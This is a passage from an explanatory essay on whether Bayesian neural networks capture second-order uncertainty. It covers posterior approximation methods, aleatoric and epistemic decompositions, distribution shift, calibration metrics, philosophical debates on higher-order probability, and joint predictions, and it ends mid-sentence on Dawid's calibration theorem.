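# Do Bayesian neural networks know what they do not know? Second-order uncertainty under distribution shift

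## What does it mean for a neural network to be uncertain about its own prediction?

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a medical scan, and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. These probabilities depend on the network's weights, which are adjustable numbers. Modern networks have millions or billions of them. Ordinary training searches for one setting of the weights that fits a collection of labelled examples, and the network predicts with only that setting. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) instead has a probability distribution over weight settings. Training updates that distribution, and the network uses many settings to make each prediction. David MacKay and Radford Neal developed the approach in the first half of the 1990s.

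Many settings of a network's weights can fit the same training examples and still give different predictions on a new input. The size of that difference is the posterior spread, and researchers often read it as the network's uncertainty about its own prediction. Ordinary networks can be very confident on inputs unlike anything in their training data, and Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023), in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, expect a Bayesian neural network to give more uncertainty there. If it does, a hospital could send the uncertain scans to a doctor and rely on the network for the rest. Whether the spread is reliable enough for this use depends on what it measures.

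### Two ways to reach 50%

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota et al., 2024) describes a classifier that estimates from an X-ray the probability that a bone needs a cast. For one scan it returns 50%. The scan may be ambiguous, meaning that half of all patients whose scans look like this one need a cast, and further training would not let the classifier tell from the image which ones do. Or the scan may be clear to a good radiologist, but the training data are consistent with two readings, and the 50% is the average of one in which the patient certainly needs a cast and one in which the patient certainly does not.

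The two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses. An ambiguous scan calls for another kind of examination, while a clear scan that the network doesn't recognise calls for a specialist or more labelled scans like it. The distinction also matters in active learning, where someone chooses which examples to pay experts to label. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, point out that choosing examples by total uncertainty wastes part of the labelling budget on inputs that will stay noisy whatever the experts answer.

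A network's uncertainty about its prediction is usually divided into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even if we knew the true label probabilities. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing them, though researchers dispute how to measure it and whether the usual measures should be called epistemic.

First-order uncertainty is uncertainty about the label, and one probability per label fully expresses it, such as 50% for a cast and 50% for no cast. Second-order uncertainty is uncertainty about those probabilities, so expressing it requires a distribution over them. For an ambiguous scan, that distribution should put all its weight on a 50% probability of a cast. If the scan is clear but it is uncertain which of two readings is correct, the distribution should put half its weight on 0% and half on 100%. Any model that returns such a distribution for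 each input is a second-order predictor, whether or not it is Bayesian.

Error prediction is a model's single-number estimate of how likely, or how far, its own answer is wrong. Suppose the classifier must give one label for each of the ambiguous scans and always answers "cast". Half of those answers will be wrong, so an error prediction of 50% is exactly right, even though there is no second-order uncertainty. A model can therefore predict its own mistakes well without a distribution over label probabilities.

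### From one set of weights to many

Write $w$ for a setting of all the weights and $D$ for the training data. The prior $p(w)$ is the distribution over settings before any data come in. The likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to the labels in the training data. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over settings after training:

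$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D) = \int p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\,dw$$

The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one. To predict the label $y$ of a new input $x$, the BNN averages the predictions of all settings, each in proportion to its posterior probability. The result is the posterior predictive distribution:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw$$

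In a toy case, a network has only three possible settings, A, B and C, each with a prior probability of one third. A and B each assign the training labels twice the probability that C does, so the posterior is 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.2 for C. On a new scan, A returns a 95% probability of a cast, B returns 5% and C returns 50%. The posterior predictive probability of a cast is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5.

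Averaging discards how the predictions are spread. The posterior predictive gives one probability per label, so it is a first-order statement, and anyone who sees only the 50% still faces the original puzzle about the X-ray. The second-order distribution, which exists before averaging, assigns weight 0.4 to 95%, 0.4 to 5%, and 0.2 to 50%. Every BNN produces such a distribution at every input, so every BNN is a second-order predictor.

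The prior deserves some suspicion. As Arbel and colleagues explain, the common default is a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution on the weights, chosen largely for mathematical convenience. Single weights have no direct interpretation, so a radiologist's knowledge of bones does not translate into a statement about them. The choice of prior may matter little close to the training data, but where the data constrain the predictions only weakly, it strongly affects how far those predictions differ.

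### Approximating the posterior

The average takes one line of arithmetic with three settings, but nobody can compute the integral over millions of weights, so every working BNN approximates it. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) divides the approximations into sampling methods, which approach the exact answer as computation increases but need a lot of it, and optimisation methods, which scale better but introduce a systematic bias.

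Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is the main sampling method. It produces a chain of weight settings by simulating a particle that slides over the posterior density. If the chain runs long enough, the particle's stopping points are samples from the true posterior. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) used 512 of Google's machine-learning chips to run HMC on modestly sized networks, and noted that a single sample can take tens of thousands of passes through the training data. They offered HMC as a tool for studying posteriors and did not recommend it for everyday use.

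Variational inference approximates the posterior with a distribution from a simpler family of distributions, typically Gaussians in which every weight varies independently. It adjusts the distribution's centre and widths to bring it as close to the posterior as the family allows. The typical Gaussian has a mean and a width for each weight, which doubles the number of parameters to learn. The approximation loses any feature of the posterior that the family cannot represent.

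The Laplace approximation starts from a network trained in the ordinary way. It uses second derivatives to measure how steeply the posterior falls off around the trained weights, then fits a Gaussian with that shape. Practitioners often do this for the last layer only, which takes little compute but ignores uncertainty in the layers below.

Dropout began as a training technique that switches off a random set of units in the network at each step. In 2016, Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed leaving it on at prediction time. The same input goes through the network many times, each time with different units switched off, and the variation in the outputs serves as a proxy for posterior spread. Mathematically, this is a form of variational inference with an unusual approximating distribution.

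A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, commonly five, trained from different random starting weights. Its inventors presented it as a non-Bayesian method, and *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2025) still describes deep ensembles as lacking a fully Bayesian interpretation. But the distinction is not sharp. Izmailov and colleagues found that the predictions of deep ensembles were closer to those of HMC than the predictions of standard variational inference were. One explanation, which Gillis and Trappenberg adopt, is that variational inference and dropout explore the area around a single solution, whereas separately trained networks reach different solutions.

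All these methods produce a set of predictions for the same input, from a handful to a few hundred. Each weight setting or network that produces a prediction is called a member.

### Splitting the uncertainty in two

A set of predictions is awkward to act on, and most users want a number. The standard recipe uses Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly a probability distribution spreads over the labels. For label probabilities $p = (p_1, \dots, p_K)$ it is

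$$H(p) = -\sum_{k} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

in bits. A certain outcome has an entropy of 0 and a fair coin has an entropy of 1.

Let $p$ now be the prediction of a randomly chosen member and $\bar p = \mathbb{E}[p]$ the average over members. A natural way to express disagreement is the average distance of the members from their mean, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the distance. Writing it out gives

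$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k p_k \log_2 \frac{p_k}{\bar p_k}\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k\Big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k p_k \log_2 \bar p_k\Big]$$

The first term on the right is minus the average entropy of the members. In the term after it, $\log_2 \bar p_k$ is the same for every member, so the expectation turns $p_k$ into $\bar p_k$, and the term with its minus sign becomes $H(\bar p)$. Rearranged:

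$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[H(p)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{H(\bar p) - \mathbb{E}[H(p)]}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The epistemic part is the mutual-information measure, named after the quantity in information theory. It is how much one would expect to learn about which member is right by seeing the label. It is never negative, and it is zero only when all members agree. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) calls this split the most widely used one, and *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) uses the same formulas, with plain averages over a finite set of predictions.

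Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2023), in *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification*, propose variance in place of entropy. Let $Y$ be 1 if the patient needs a cast and 0 if not, and let $\theta$ be a member's probability for 1. Given $\theta$, the variance of $Y$ is $\theta(1-\theta)$, and the law of total variance yields

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathbb{E}[\theta(1-\theta)] + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term is the aleatoric part, and $\mathrm{Var}(\theta)$, the variance of the members' predictions, is the epistemic part. With more than two labels, one computes both parts for each label and adds the results across labels.

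Three sets of members, all with an average of 0.5, show how the measures behave:

| Members' probability of a cast | Total entropy | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part (mutual information) | Total variance | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part (variance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Half at 0, half at 1 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
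| Half at 0.1, half at 0.9 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

The top two rows show the two X-rays. In the bottom row, each member has an entropy of 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15 ≈ 0.47 bits, which leaves about 0.53 bits of the 1-bit total for disagreement between members. Disagreement makes up 53% of the total uncertainty when measured by entropy and 64% when measured by variance.

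Variance and mutual information can rank the same disagreements differently. Two ensemble members that predict probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 are as far apart as two that predict 0 and 0.2, and the variance is 0.01 for both pairs. But the mutual information is about 0.03 bits for the first pair and 0.11 for the second, nearly four times as much, because entropy changes faster near certainty. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, consider this dependence on location a defect, and variance doesn't have it.

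Another of their objections is harder to answer, namely that the measure does not peak where one would expect, for a model with no information. Such a model is usually represented by an even spread of $\theta$ from 0 to 1, which scores only about 0.28 bits, against 1 bit for members split between 0 and 1. The paper on gradient norms recommends variance as also free of this fault, but variance has it too, since the even spread has a variance of 1/12, or about 0.08, and the split has 0.25. On both measures, a high value indicates that the members contradict one another, not that the model has no information.

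Any such split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty describes the ensemble's members, which may all be wrong. If every network returns 50% for a scan that any radiologist could read, the formula yields 1 bit of aleatoric and 0 bits of epistemic uncertainty, and both figures are incorrect. Wimmer and colleagues note that the aleatoric figure is the learner's current best guess, and that nobody can tell from the figure alone how far off it is. An ensemble of only five or ten members may also miss whole regions of plausible predictions, which distorts the epistemic figure most.

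### When the data change

Distribution shift, which comes in several kinds, is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. A warning that a prediction may be wrong would be most valuable under such a shift.

Under covariate shift, the input distribution $p(x)$ changes while the relation between input and label, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. An example is a classifier trained on adults' scans and then used in a children's hospital. The images look different, but the relation between a given image and whether a cast is needed hasn't changed.

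Under label shift, the label proportions $p(y)$ change, while the distribution of inputs with a given label, $p(x \mid y)$, stays the same. Suppose 20% of patients needed a cast in the training data, but 40% do in an icy winter. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a patient with a given scan needs a cast rise by a factor of (0.4/0.6)/(0.2/0.8) ≈ 2.7, so a probability that used to be 50% should now be about 73%. Posterior spread depends only on the image and the training data, so the shift doesn't change it, however well the posterior is approximated.

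When an input belongs to a new class, its correct label is not among those the network can assign. For example, a scan may show a bone tumour when the network can only divide its probability between "cast" and "no cast". No distribution over those two probabilities includes the right answer. At best, the ensemble members will disagree because the image is unfamiliar.

Researchers imitate these situations with standard image datasets. Gillis and Trappenberg list the usual approaches, which are to test the network on increasingly corrupted versions of the training images or to switch from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, to SVHN, a set of house-number images. The digits in SVHN are new classes for a network with labels such as "frog" and "truck". Recognising such inputs, often by an uncertainty score, is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection.

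### Scoring uncertainty

Calibration is the oldest check. A classifier $h$ is calibrated if, among all inputs to which it gives probability $q$, the label occurs with frequency $q$:

$$P(Y = 1 \mid h(X) = q) = q \quad \text{for every } q$$

The expected calibration error (ECE) measures how poorly calibrated a classifier is. One sorts the predictions into bins by probability, finds the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of cases in its bin. For example, if 60 scans have an average prediction of 80% and 42 of those patients need a cast, the gap is 10 points. If another 40 scans have an average prediction of 30% and 12 of those patients need one, the gap is 0. The ECE is then 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. With more than two labels, the common version compares the probability of the top label with how often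 that label is correct. The result depends on how one chooses the bins.

A classifier can get a good ECE without using the image. If it predicts the overall share of patients who need a cast for every patient, it is perfectly calibrated. Calibration also cannot distinguish the two X-rays. As Ahdritz and colleagues stress, a 50% prediction is calibrated if half the patients who receive it turn out to need a cast, whether all their scans are ambiguous or half are clearly positive and half clearly negative.

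The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well an uncertainty score ranks unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input has a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The AUROC can also measure how well the score ranks wrong answers above right ones. Because it depends only on the order of the scores, a model whose uncertainty is 0.01 bits on every familiar scan and 0.02 bits on every unfamiliar one has an AUROC of 1, even though no doctor would treat 0.02 bits as a warning.

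Selective prediction uses the ranking to decide which cases the system answers and which it passes to a person. The system answers only when its uncertainty is below a threshold. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, risk is the error rate among them, and a risk–coverage curve plots one against the other. If a classifier makes 100 errors on 1,000 scans, and the 200 scans with the highest uncertainty contain 76 of them, then passing those 200 to a person lowers the risk from 10% to 3%. Here too, any score that ranks the cases the same way gives the same curve.

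### The question in testable form

We can now make the question "Do BNNs know what they do not know?" measurable by asking whether a BNN's second-order uncertainty rises where the model is wrong, and whether it rises by the right amount.

A classifier can pick the wrong label even when its predicted probability is correct. If both labels are equally likely for a set of ambiguous scans, a classifier that returns 50% picks the wrong label half the time, yet its probability is exactly right and its second-order uncertainty ought to be zero. Second-order uncertainty should track the distance between the averaged prediction and the true label probability. That probability is almost never known, because each patient has only one outcome, so most experiments use wrong labels or unfamiliar inputs instead. Wrong labels are a flawed substitute because they are also common in ambiguous cases, so a score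 that only detects ambiguity will look good.

The right amount of uncertainty about a prediction is easiest to state as a variance. When half the members of an ensemble return 0.1 and half return 0.9, the variance is 0.16. If that report is accurate, the true label probabilities of all the scans that receive it lie at an average squared distance of 0.16 from 0.5, typically 0.4 away. This follows from what Ahdritz and colleagues call higher-order calibration, which requires the reported distribution to match the true spread of label probabilities among the cases that receive it. Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, proposes a weaker condition that needs only ordinary labels, namely that the reported variance should equal the members' average squared distance from the observed frequency of the label. That distance is always the variance plus the squared error of the average prediction,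 so a model passes if its average prediction matches the observed frequency for each reported distribution. An ensemble split evenly between 0 and 1 would therefore pass on scans whose true label probability is always 0.5, even though it reports the largest possible variance and the true probabilities do not vary at all.

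## Does a probability about a probability say anything that a single probability does not?

Checking whether a second-order distribution is accurate makes sense only if the distribution has some content beyond its average. Most people feel that it does. Hosni (2012), in *Towards a Bayesian Theory of Second-Order Uncertainty*, gives the example of settling a matter by tossing a coin. Someone may prefer their own coin, which has never seemed unfair, to a stranger's coin they know nothing about, even though they would give heads a probability of 50% in both cases. Hosni quotes the economist David Schmeidler, who complained that symmetric information leads to a probability of 1/2 whether there is a little of it or a lot. But there is a short argument that the difference between the two coins doesn't matter, and it is hard to fault for a single toss.

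### Why one number is enough for one bet

Let $\theta$ be the unknown probability that a patient needs a cast, let $q(\theta)$ be a distribution over its possible values, and let $\bar\theta$ be the average of that distribution. The argument has four premises:

1. A probability matters only through the decisions it supports.
2. The payoff depends on the chosen act and on this one patient's label, and on nothing else.
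3. Anyone who learned the value of $\theta$ would adopt it as their own probability that the patient needs a cast.
4. The best act is the one with the highest expected payoff.

Write $u(a,1)$ for the payoff of act $a$ if the patient needs a cast and $u(a,0)$ for its payoff if not. The expected payoff is then

$$\int \big[\theta\,u(a,1) + (1-\theta)\,u(a,0)\big]\,q(\theta)\,d\theta = \bar\theta\,u(a,1) + (1-\bar\theta)\,u(a,0)$$

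The expected loss is linear in $\theta$, so integrating over $q$ replaces $\theta$ with its mean, and no other feature of $q$ affects the result. Suppose an unnecessary cast has a loss of 1 and a missing one has a loss of 4. If $\theta$ is certainly 0.5, the expected loss is 0.5 with a cast and 2 without. The expected losses are the same if $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, objected to second-order probabilities because an event with an uncertain probability still has an average probability, and that average plays the role the second-order probability was supposed to take over. He also feared that a second order would lead to an endless series of higher orders. Pearl (1987), in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, puts the first objection in terms of betting. A person who has to bet on the next toss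 of a suspect coin, with no idea which way it might be biased, must bet as though it were fair.

Bruno de Finetti had a more basic objection. According to Berkovitz's *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, he held that probabilities are coherent degrees of expectation and that no objective interpretation of them makes sense. On that view, a coin has no true probability of heads for anyone to be unsure about. In a 2001 mailing-list exchange among AI researchers, *"Higher-order" probabilities*, Kathryn Laskey asked what a higher-order probability refers to and whether using one commits us to "true" probabilities in the world. A reply on behalf of the physicist E. T. Jaynes was that it should not, because believing in such probabilities would mistake a state of information for a property of the coin.

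Someone who prefers their own coin even for a single toss has to give up the premise about expected payoff. Hosni describes a research programme that rejects this premise on the ground that some uncertainties cannot be given probabilities. That argument does not support Bayesian neural networks, which use probabilities throughout. A defender of these networks can instead keep the premise and question what the inner probability refers to or the restriction to a single label.

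### What the inner probability could be

In *Higher Order Degrees of Belief* (1980), the philosopher Brian Skyrms responds to the objection that second-order probabilities are meaningless. He argues that even if probabilities are only degrees of belief, a person's degree of belief is a matter of fact, and one can be uncertain about it as about any other fact. Isaac Levi rejects this kind of argument because he holds that a degree of belief is neither true nor false, and so cannot be more or less probable. But he also disagrees with de Finetti and Savage, because he thinks that some hypotheses that specify probabilities are true or false, and that uncertainty about those is ordinary uncertainty.

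Haim Gaifman, in *A Theory of Higher Order Probabilities* (1986, reprinted in 2016), supplied the mathematics. He treats "the probability of $A$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6" as an event with a probability of its own. The inner probability may belong to an expert, or to the same person at a later stage with more information. What connects the levels is the rule that, if the expert's probability for $A$ is $r$, one's own should be $r$ too:

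$$P(A \mid \text{expert's probability of } A = r) = r$$

It follows that one's present probability equals the average of the probabilities the expert might give, so the collapse is a theorem of this framework. The inner probability still matters because one can bet on what the expert will say or plan around it. If a radiologist would read the X-ray with certainty, one way or the other, asking her first lowers the expected loss in the example above from 0.5 to 0, so her opinion is worth up to 0.5. If the X-ray is ambiguous, she will say 50% and her opinion is worth nothing.

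Pearl explains uncertainty about a probability without appealing to an expert. Building on an idea de Finetti proposed in 1977, he holds that we are unsure of a probability when we can think of other facts that may well be true and would change it considerably. He imagines a coin minted in a dishonest gambler's basement, which has an 80% chance of being fair, a 10% chance of landing heads 60% of the time and a 10% chance of landing heads 40% of the time. The probability of heads averages 0.5, as it does for a coin from one's own pocket, but its variance is 0.002, compared with almost zero for the pocket coin. This variance follows from the possibilities and their probabilities, so nobody has to judge it separately.

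His football example, taken from de Finetti, works the same way. A team's chance of winning depends on whether its star player is suspended, whether the field is dry and whether the players get a bonus. The eight combinations give chances between 0.4 and 0.7, with an average of 0.53 and a standard deviation of 0.078. If it turns out that the star can play and the forecast favours rain, the average rises to 0.556 and the standard deviation falls to 0.063.

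Pearl notes de Finetti's warning that a clever choice of which facts to count can produce any spread one likes. Suppose a hidden bell will ring if and only if a coin lands heads. Given whether it rings, the probability of heads is 0 or 1, yet learning that the bell exists makes nobody less sure that an ordinary coin has a 50% chance of heads. Pearl therefore excludes consequences of the event and counts its direct causes, together with other possible causes of whatever has been observed. Even then, the spread depends on how finely one describes the world. If the model included all of Newtonian mechanics, the initial conditions would determine almost every toss, and the 50% would look like pure ignorance. In a BNN, the possibilities are the weight settings, and the designer decides which ones to include by choosing an architecture and a prior.

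Pearl concludes that second-order probabilities need no notation of their own, because the model that yields the probability already contains the spread. Henry Kyburg's *Higher Order Probabilities* (1987) similarly shows that one can always replace them with the marginals of a joint distribution. Both are right about BNNs. The posterior $p(w \mid D)$ and the predictions $p(y \mid x, w)$ together form an ordinary joint distribution over weights and labels, and posterior spread is a feature of that distribution. A single probability still leaves out the spread, because 50% on its own does not determine the joint distribution it came from.

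### Several outcomes that share one probability

De Finetti himself proved the theorem that gives second-order distributions a meaning without objective probabilities. Suppose someone considers an unlimited sequence of tosses and thinks that the order of the results is irrelevant, so that heads–tails is as probable as tails–heads, and likewise for longer runs. Then there is exactly one distribution $q$ such that their probability for any particular sequence of $n$ tosses with $k$ heads is

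$$\int \theta^k (1-\theta)^{n-k}\,q(\theta)\,d\theta$$

The person's opinions about observable sequences imply a $q$ even if the person does not believe that $\theta$ exists. Two people with different $q$ must disagree about the probability of some sequence.

The formula also shows that the argument about single bets fails once there are two or more tosses. The probability that all $n$ tosses land heads is the average of $\theta^n$. For one toss, this is the average of $\theta$. For two, it is the average of $\theta^2$, which equals $\bar\theta^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$ and so depends on the variance as well as the mean. Longer runs also depend on higher moments. The variance of an ensemble's predictions therefore predicts how much more often two cases with the same unknown probability will have the same label than two independent cases would.

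Learning depends on the same quantity. By the definition of conditional probability, the chance of a second positive after a first is the average of $\theta^2$ divided by the average of $\theta$, which equals $\bar\theta + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)/\bar\theta$. This is easy to compute with Beta distributions, because Beta($a$, $b$) averages $a/(a+b)$ and each positive case adds 1 to $a$, while each negative case adds 1 to $b$. Beta(1,1) spreads its weight evenly from 0 to 1, and Beta(100,100) has nearly all of it between 0.4 and 0.6.

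| Distribution over $\theta$ | Average | Variance | Chance that two cases are both positive | Chance of a positive after one positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Beta(100,100) | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.251 | 0.502 |
| Beta(1,1) | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 0 or 1 with equal chance | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

Beta(1,1) and Beta(100,100) both have a mean of 0.5, but after ten positives in a row the mean of the first rises to 0.92 and that of the second only to 0.52. Someone who had stored only the 0.5 could not tell which update to make.

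Second-order uncertainty can also change while the first-order probability stays the same. Pearl describes a defective machine that produces 49% double-headed coins, 49% double-tailed coins and 2% fair ones. A coin from this machine has a 50% chance of landing heads, but nobody would have much confidence in that figure. If two tosses give a tail and a head, the coin must be fair. The probability of heads is still 50%, but the doubt about it is gone, and a record of the average probability alone would not show this change.

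### Why decisions can need joint predictions

Wen, Osband and colleagues at DeepMind use such examples to argue for second-order uncertainty in *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021). They distinguish marginal predictions, about the label of one input, from joint predictions, about the labels of several inputs together. They show that perfect marginal predictions can still lead to poor decisions.

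One of their examples is a service that recommends two films to a new customer and succeeds if she enjoys at least one. Half of customers are almost certain to enjoy film 1 and dislike film 2, and the other half are the reverse. Each group enjoys one of films 3 and 4 with probability 0.73 and the other with probability 0.5, and the two groups prefer different ones. Individually, films 3 and 4 look best, with a 0.62 probability of being enjoyed, against 0.5 for films 1 and 2. But a customer offered films 3 and 4 dislikes both with probability 0.27 × 0.5, or about 13%, while a customer offered films 1 and 2 is almost sure to enjoy one. The marginal predictions are correct for all four films, but they don't show that different customers dislike films 1 and 2.

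The other example is a row of slot machines. All but one pay out half the time, and the last pays either always or never, with equal chance. The best plan is to try the last machine first, stay with it if it pays, and switch to another if it doesn't. Over 100 plays, this yields 74.75 payouts on average, compared with 50 for a player who never tries the last machine. Every machine has a marginal probability of 0.5 of paying out, so a player who knows only the marginals has no reason to start with the last one.

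Wen and colleagues also prove a bound that covers both the single bet and these cases. If the payoff lies between 0 and 1 and depends on $\tau$ labels, choosing by an approximate joint prediction of those labels instead of the exact Bayesian one lowers the expected payoff by at most $\sqrt{2d_\tau}$, where $d_\tau$ is the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence between the exact prediction and the approximate one. When $\tau = 1$, accurate marginals suffice, but a decision that depends on ten labels needs a good joint prediction of all ten.

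For slot machines and similar problems with $K$ actions and $T$ rounds, they bound the regret, which is the expected shortfall against a player who knew the best action from the start:

$$\text{Regret}(T) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} K T \log K} + \Big(\frac{K}{\sqrt{2\tau}} + \sqrt{2\epsilon}\Big) T$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest divergence allowed when predicting $\tau$ outcomes of every action jointly. The first term becomes negligible per round as play goes on, but the terms in brackets do not. The bound is loose, since with ten actions, reducing $K/\sqrt{2\tau}$ to 0.1 per round requires $\tau = 5{,}000$. It shows that good joint predictions are enough in principle, but gives little indication of how good they must be in practice.

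Another theorem applies to a learner that receives cases one at a time, updates its stored parameters after each and never revisits old data. Even if it is scored only on marginal predictions, it must retain nearly all the information in past data about the joint distribution of future labels to achieve a near-perfect score. The Beta example is the simplest instance, because the marginal prediction after the next update depends on the current variance. The requirement does not apply to a system that keeps its old data and retrains from scratch.

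Do the usual methods make good joint predictions? Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural Testbed*, generated classification problems from random neural networks, so that they knew the true label probabilities and could score predictions against them. Each input had two dimensions and each label two values. They measured the divergence from the truth for one label and for ten labels jointly, where lower is better:

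| Method | One label | Ten labels jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Variational inference | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Sampling (stochastic Langevin) | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The methods have similar marginal scores, which measure predictions of single labels. On the joint score, which measures predictions of ten labels together, the deep ensemble, dropout and variational inference do about as well as one network with no second-order uncertainty. Prior functions add a fixed random network to each ensemble member so that members keep differing where data are scarce. They lower the ensemble's joint score by a quarter and leave its marginal score almost unchanged. An ensemble's average prediction can therefore be right even when the spread of its members' predictions is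 wrong.

Osband and colleagues then used most of these methods to choose among 1,000 actions over 50,000 rounds, leaving out the sampler because it required too much computation. Regret correlated strongly with the joint score but not significantly with the marginal score. The networks that generated the data resembled the networks that learned from them, which made the test easier than most real problems. The result also comes from largely the same group that developed the theory.

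Wang, Sun and Grosse (2021), however, found that for regression models, joint likelihood scores depend almost entirely on the marginal ones in practice. The two findings may be compatible. Labels are informative about each other only if their inputs are related, and ten random points are close together in two dimensions but usually not in hundreds. A joint score on unrelated inputs would reflect little of the difference between second-order distributions, even if that difference were large.

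### Does the series ever end?

Savage's worry about an endless hierarchy still applies. If we need a distribution over a label's probability to express uncertainty about the label, we seem to need a distribution over distributions to express uncertainty about that one, and so on.

Suppose a workshop uses one of two machines, with equal chance. The sound machine makes only fair coins, and the broken one makes double-headed and double-tailed coins in equal numbers. For a coin from this workshop there are now three levels, namely the result of the toss, the coin's probability of heads, and the machine that determines how such probabilities are distributed. Averaging over the machines gives a single distribution with weight 0.25 on 0, 0.5 on 0.5 and 0.25 on 1. The chance of two heads in two tosses is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.375 with all three levels, and the averaged distribution gives 0.375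 as well. The agreement holds for any number of tosses. If $r$ is the distribution over machines $m$, and $q_m$ is the distribution over $\theta$ that machine $m$ produces, then

$$\int\!\!\int \theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,q_m(\theta)\,d\theta\;r(m)\,dm = \int \theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,\bar q(\theta)\,d\theta, \qquad \bar q(\theta) = \int q_m(\theta)\,r(m)\,dm$$

Averaging out the third level, or any higher level, leaves the probability of every possible sequence of tosses of that coin unchanged, whereas averaging out the second level preserved only the probabilities for a single toss.

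A second coin from the same machine changes this. If the first coin lands heads and then tails, it is fair, so the machine is the sound one and the second coin must be fair too. The chance that the second coin lands heads twice then drops from 0.375 to 0.25. Someone who had kept only the averaged distribution, and treated each coin as an independent draw from it, would have stayed at 0.375. The third level has observable consequences once there are many groups, each with its own probability, though it may take several draws from a group to see them. If each coin is tossed only once, both machines produce heads half the time, and no number of coins would distinguish them.

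The series therefore has only as many levels as the groupings in the data justify. If fracture rates differ between hospitals, that justifies a distribution over rates, and if hospitals vary more in some countries than in others, that justifies a distribution over those distributions. A BNN trained on one pooled dataset often has no such grouping. A designer who is unsure how wide the Gaussian prior on the weights should be can put a distribution on its width, but for a single network, averaging over the possible widths gives another prior on the weights. That prior may be better and may change the predictions, but it does not add another level of uncertainty.

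"Knowing what one does not know about what one does not know" thus has a clear meaning when there are many groups to compare. For a single unknown probability, the second-order distribution already includes uncertainty about how uncertain to be, which usually makes it wider. That distribution can still be wrong, as the deep ensemble's was on the testbed, but adding another distribution over it would not reveal the error. Detecting the error requires outcomes that share an unknown probability, such as two labels for the same case. Further levels also cannot help if the truth lies outside every possibility the model allows, because averaging over those possibilities only produces a mixture of them.

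## Can a Bayesian model doubt its own assumptions?

Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis with a prior probability of zero keeps a probability of zero whatever the data, so a posterior can give probability only to hypotheses that the prior allowed. Suppose a machine produces heads and tails in strict alternation. A statistician models it as a coin with independent tosses and an unknown probability of heads $\theta$, with a uniform prior from 0 to 1. After 1,000 results, the posterior is Beta(501,501), with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.016. The model gives the next toss a 50% chance of heads with almost no second-order uncertainty, although the alternating pattern makes the result predictable. More data only narrow the posterior further, because the tosses are independent under every value of $\theta$.

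The statistician could have avoided this by giving strict alternation a prior probability of 1%. Ten alternating results have a probability of 1/2 under alternation, where only the first result is uncertain, and 1/2,772 under the coin model. The odds on alternation would rise from 1:99 to 14:1. So a Bayesian can doubt an assumption if the prior includes an alternative to it. But the mixture of the two hypotheses is itself a model, and it does not include a machine that repeats heads, heads, tails. Adding that pattern would still leave out others.

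### Sure of being calibrated

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) proves that, in one important case, a model's probabilities cannot express doubt about the model as a whole, however broad it is. Dawid considers a weather forecaster who states a probability of rain each evening, having seen the weather on every earlier day. The forecaster is coherent, which here means that all the forecasts come from one joint distribution $\Pi$ over everything that could happen, updated by conditioning.

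Now choose a test set of days by any rule that uses only what the forecaster knows the evening before, such as "all days with a forecast near 30%" or "all days after a rainy one". Let $p_k$ be the share of rainy days among those chosen up to day $k$, and $\pi_k$ the average forecast for them. If the test set never stops growing, then

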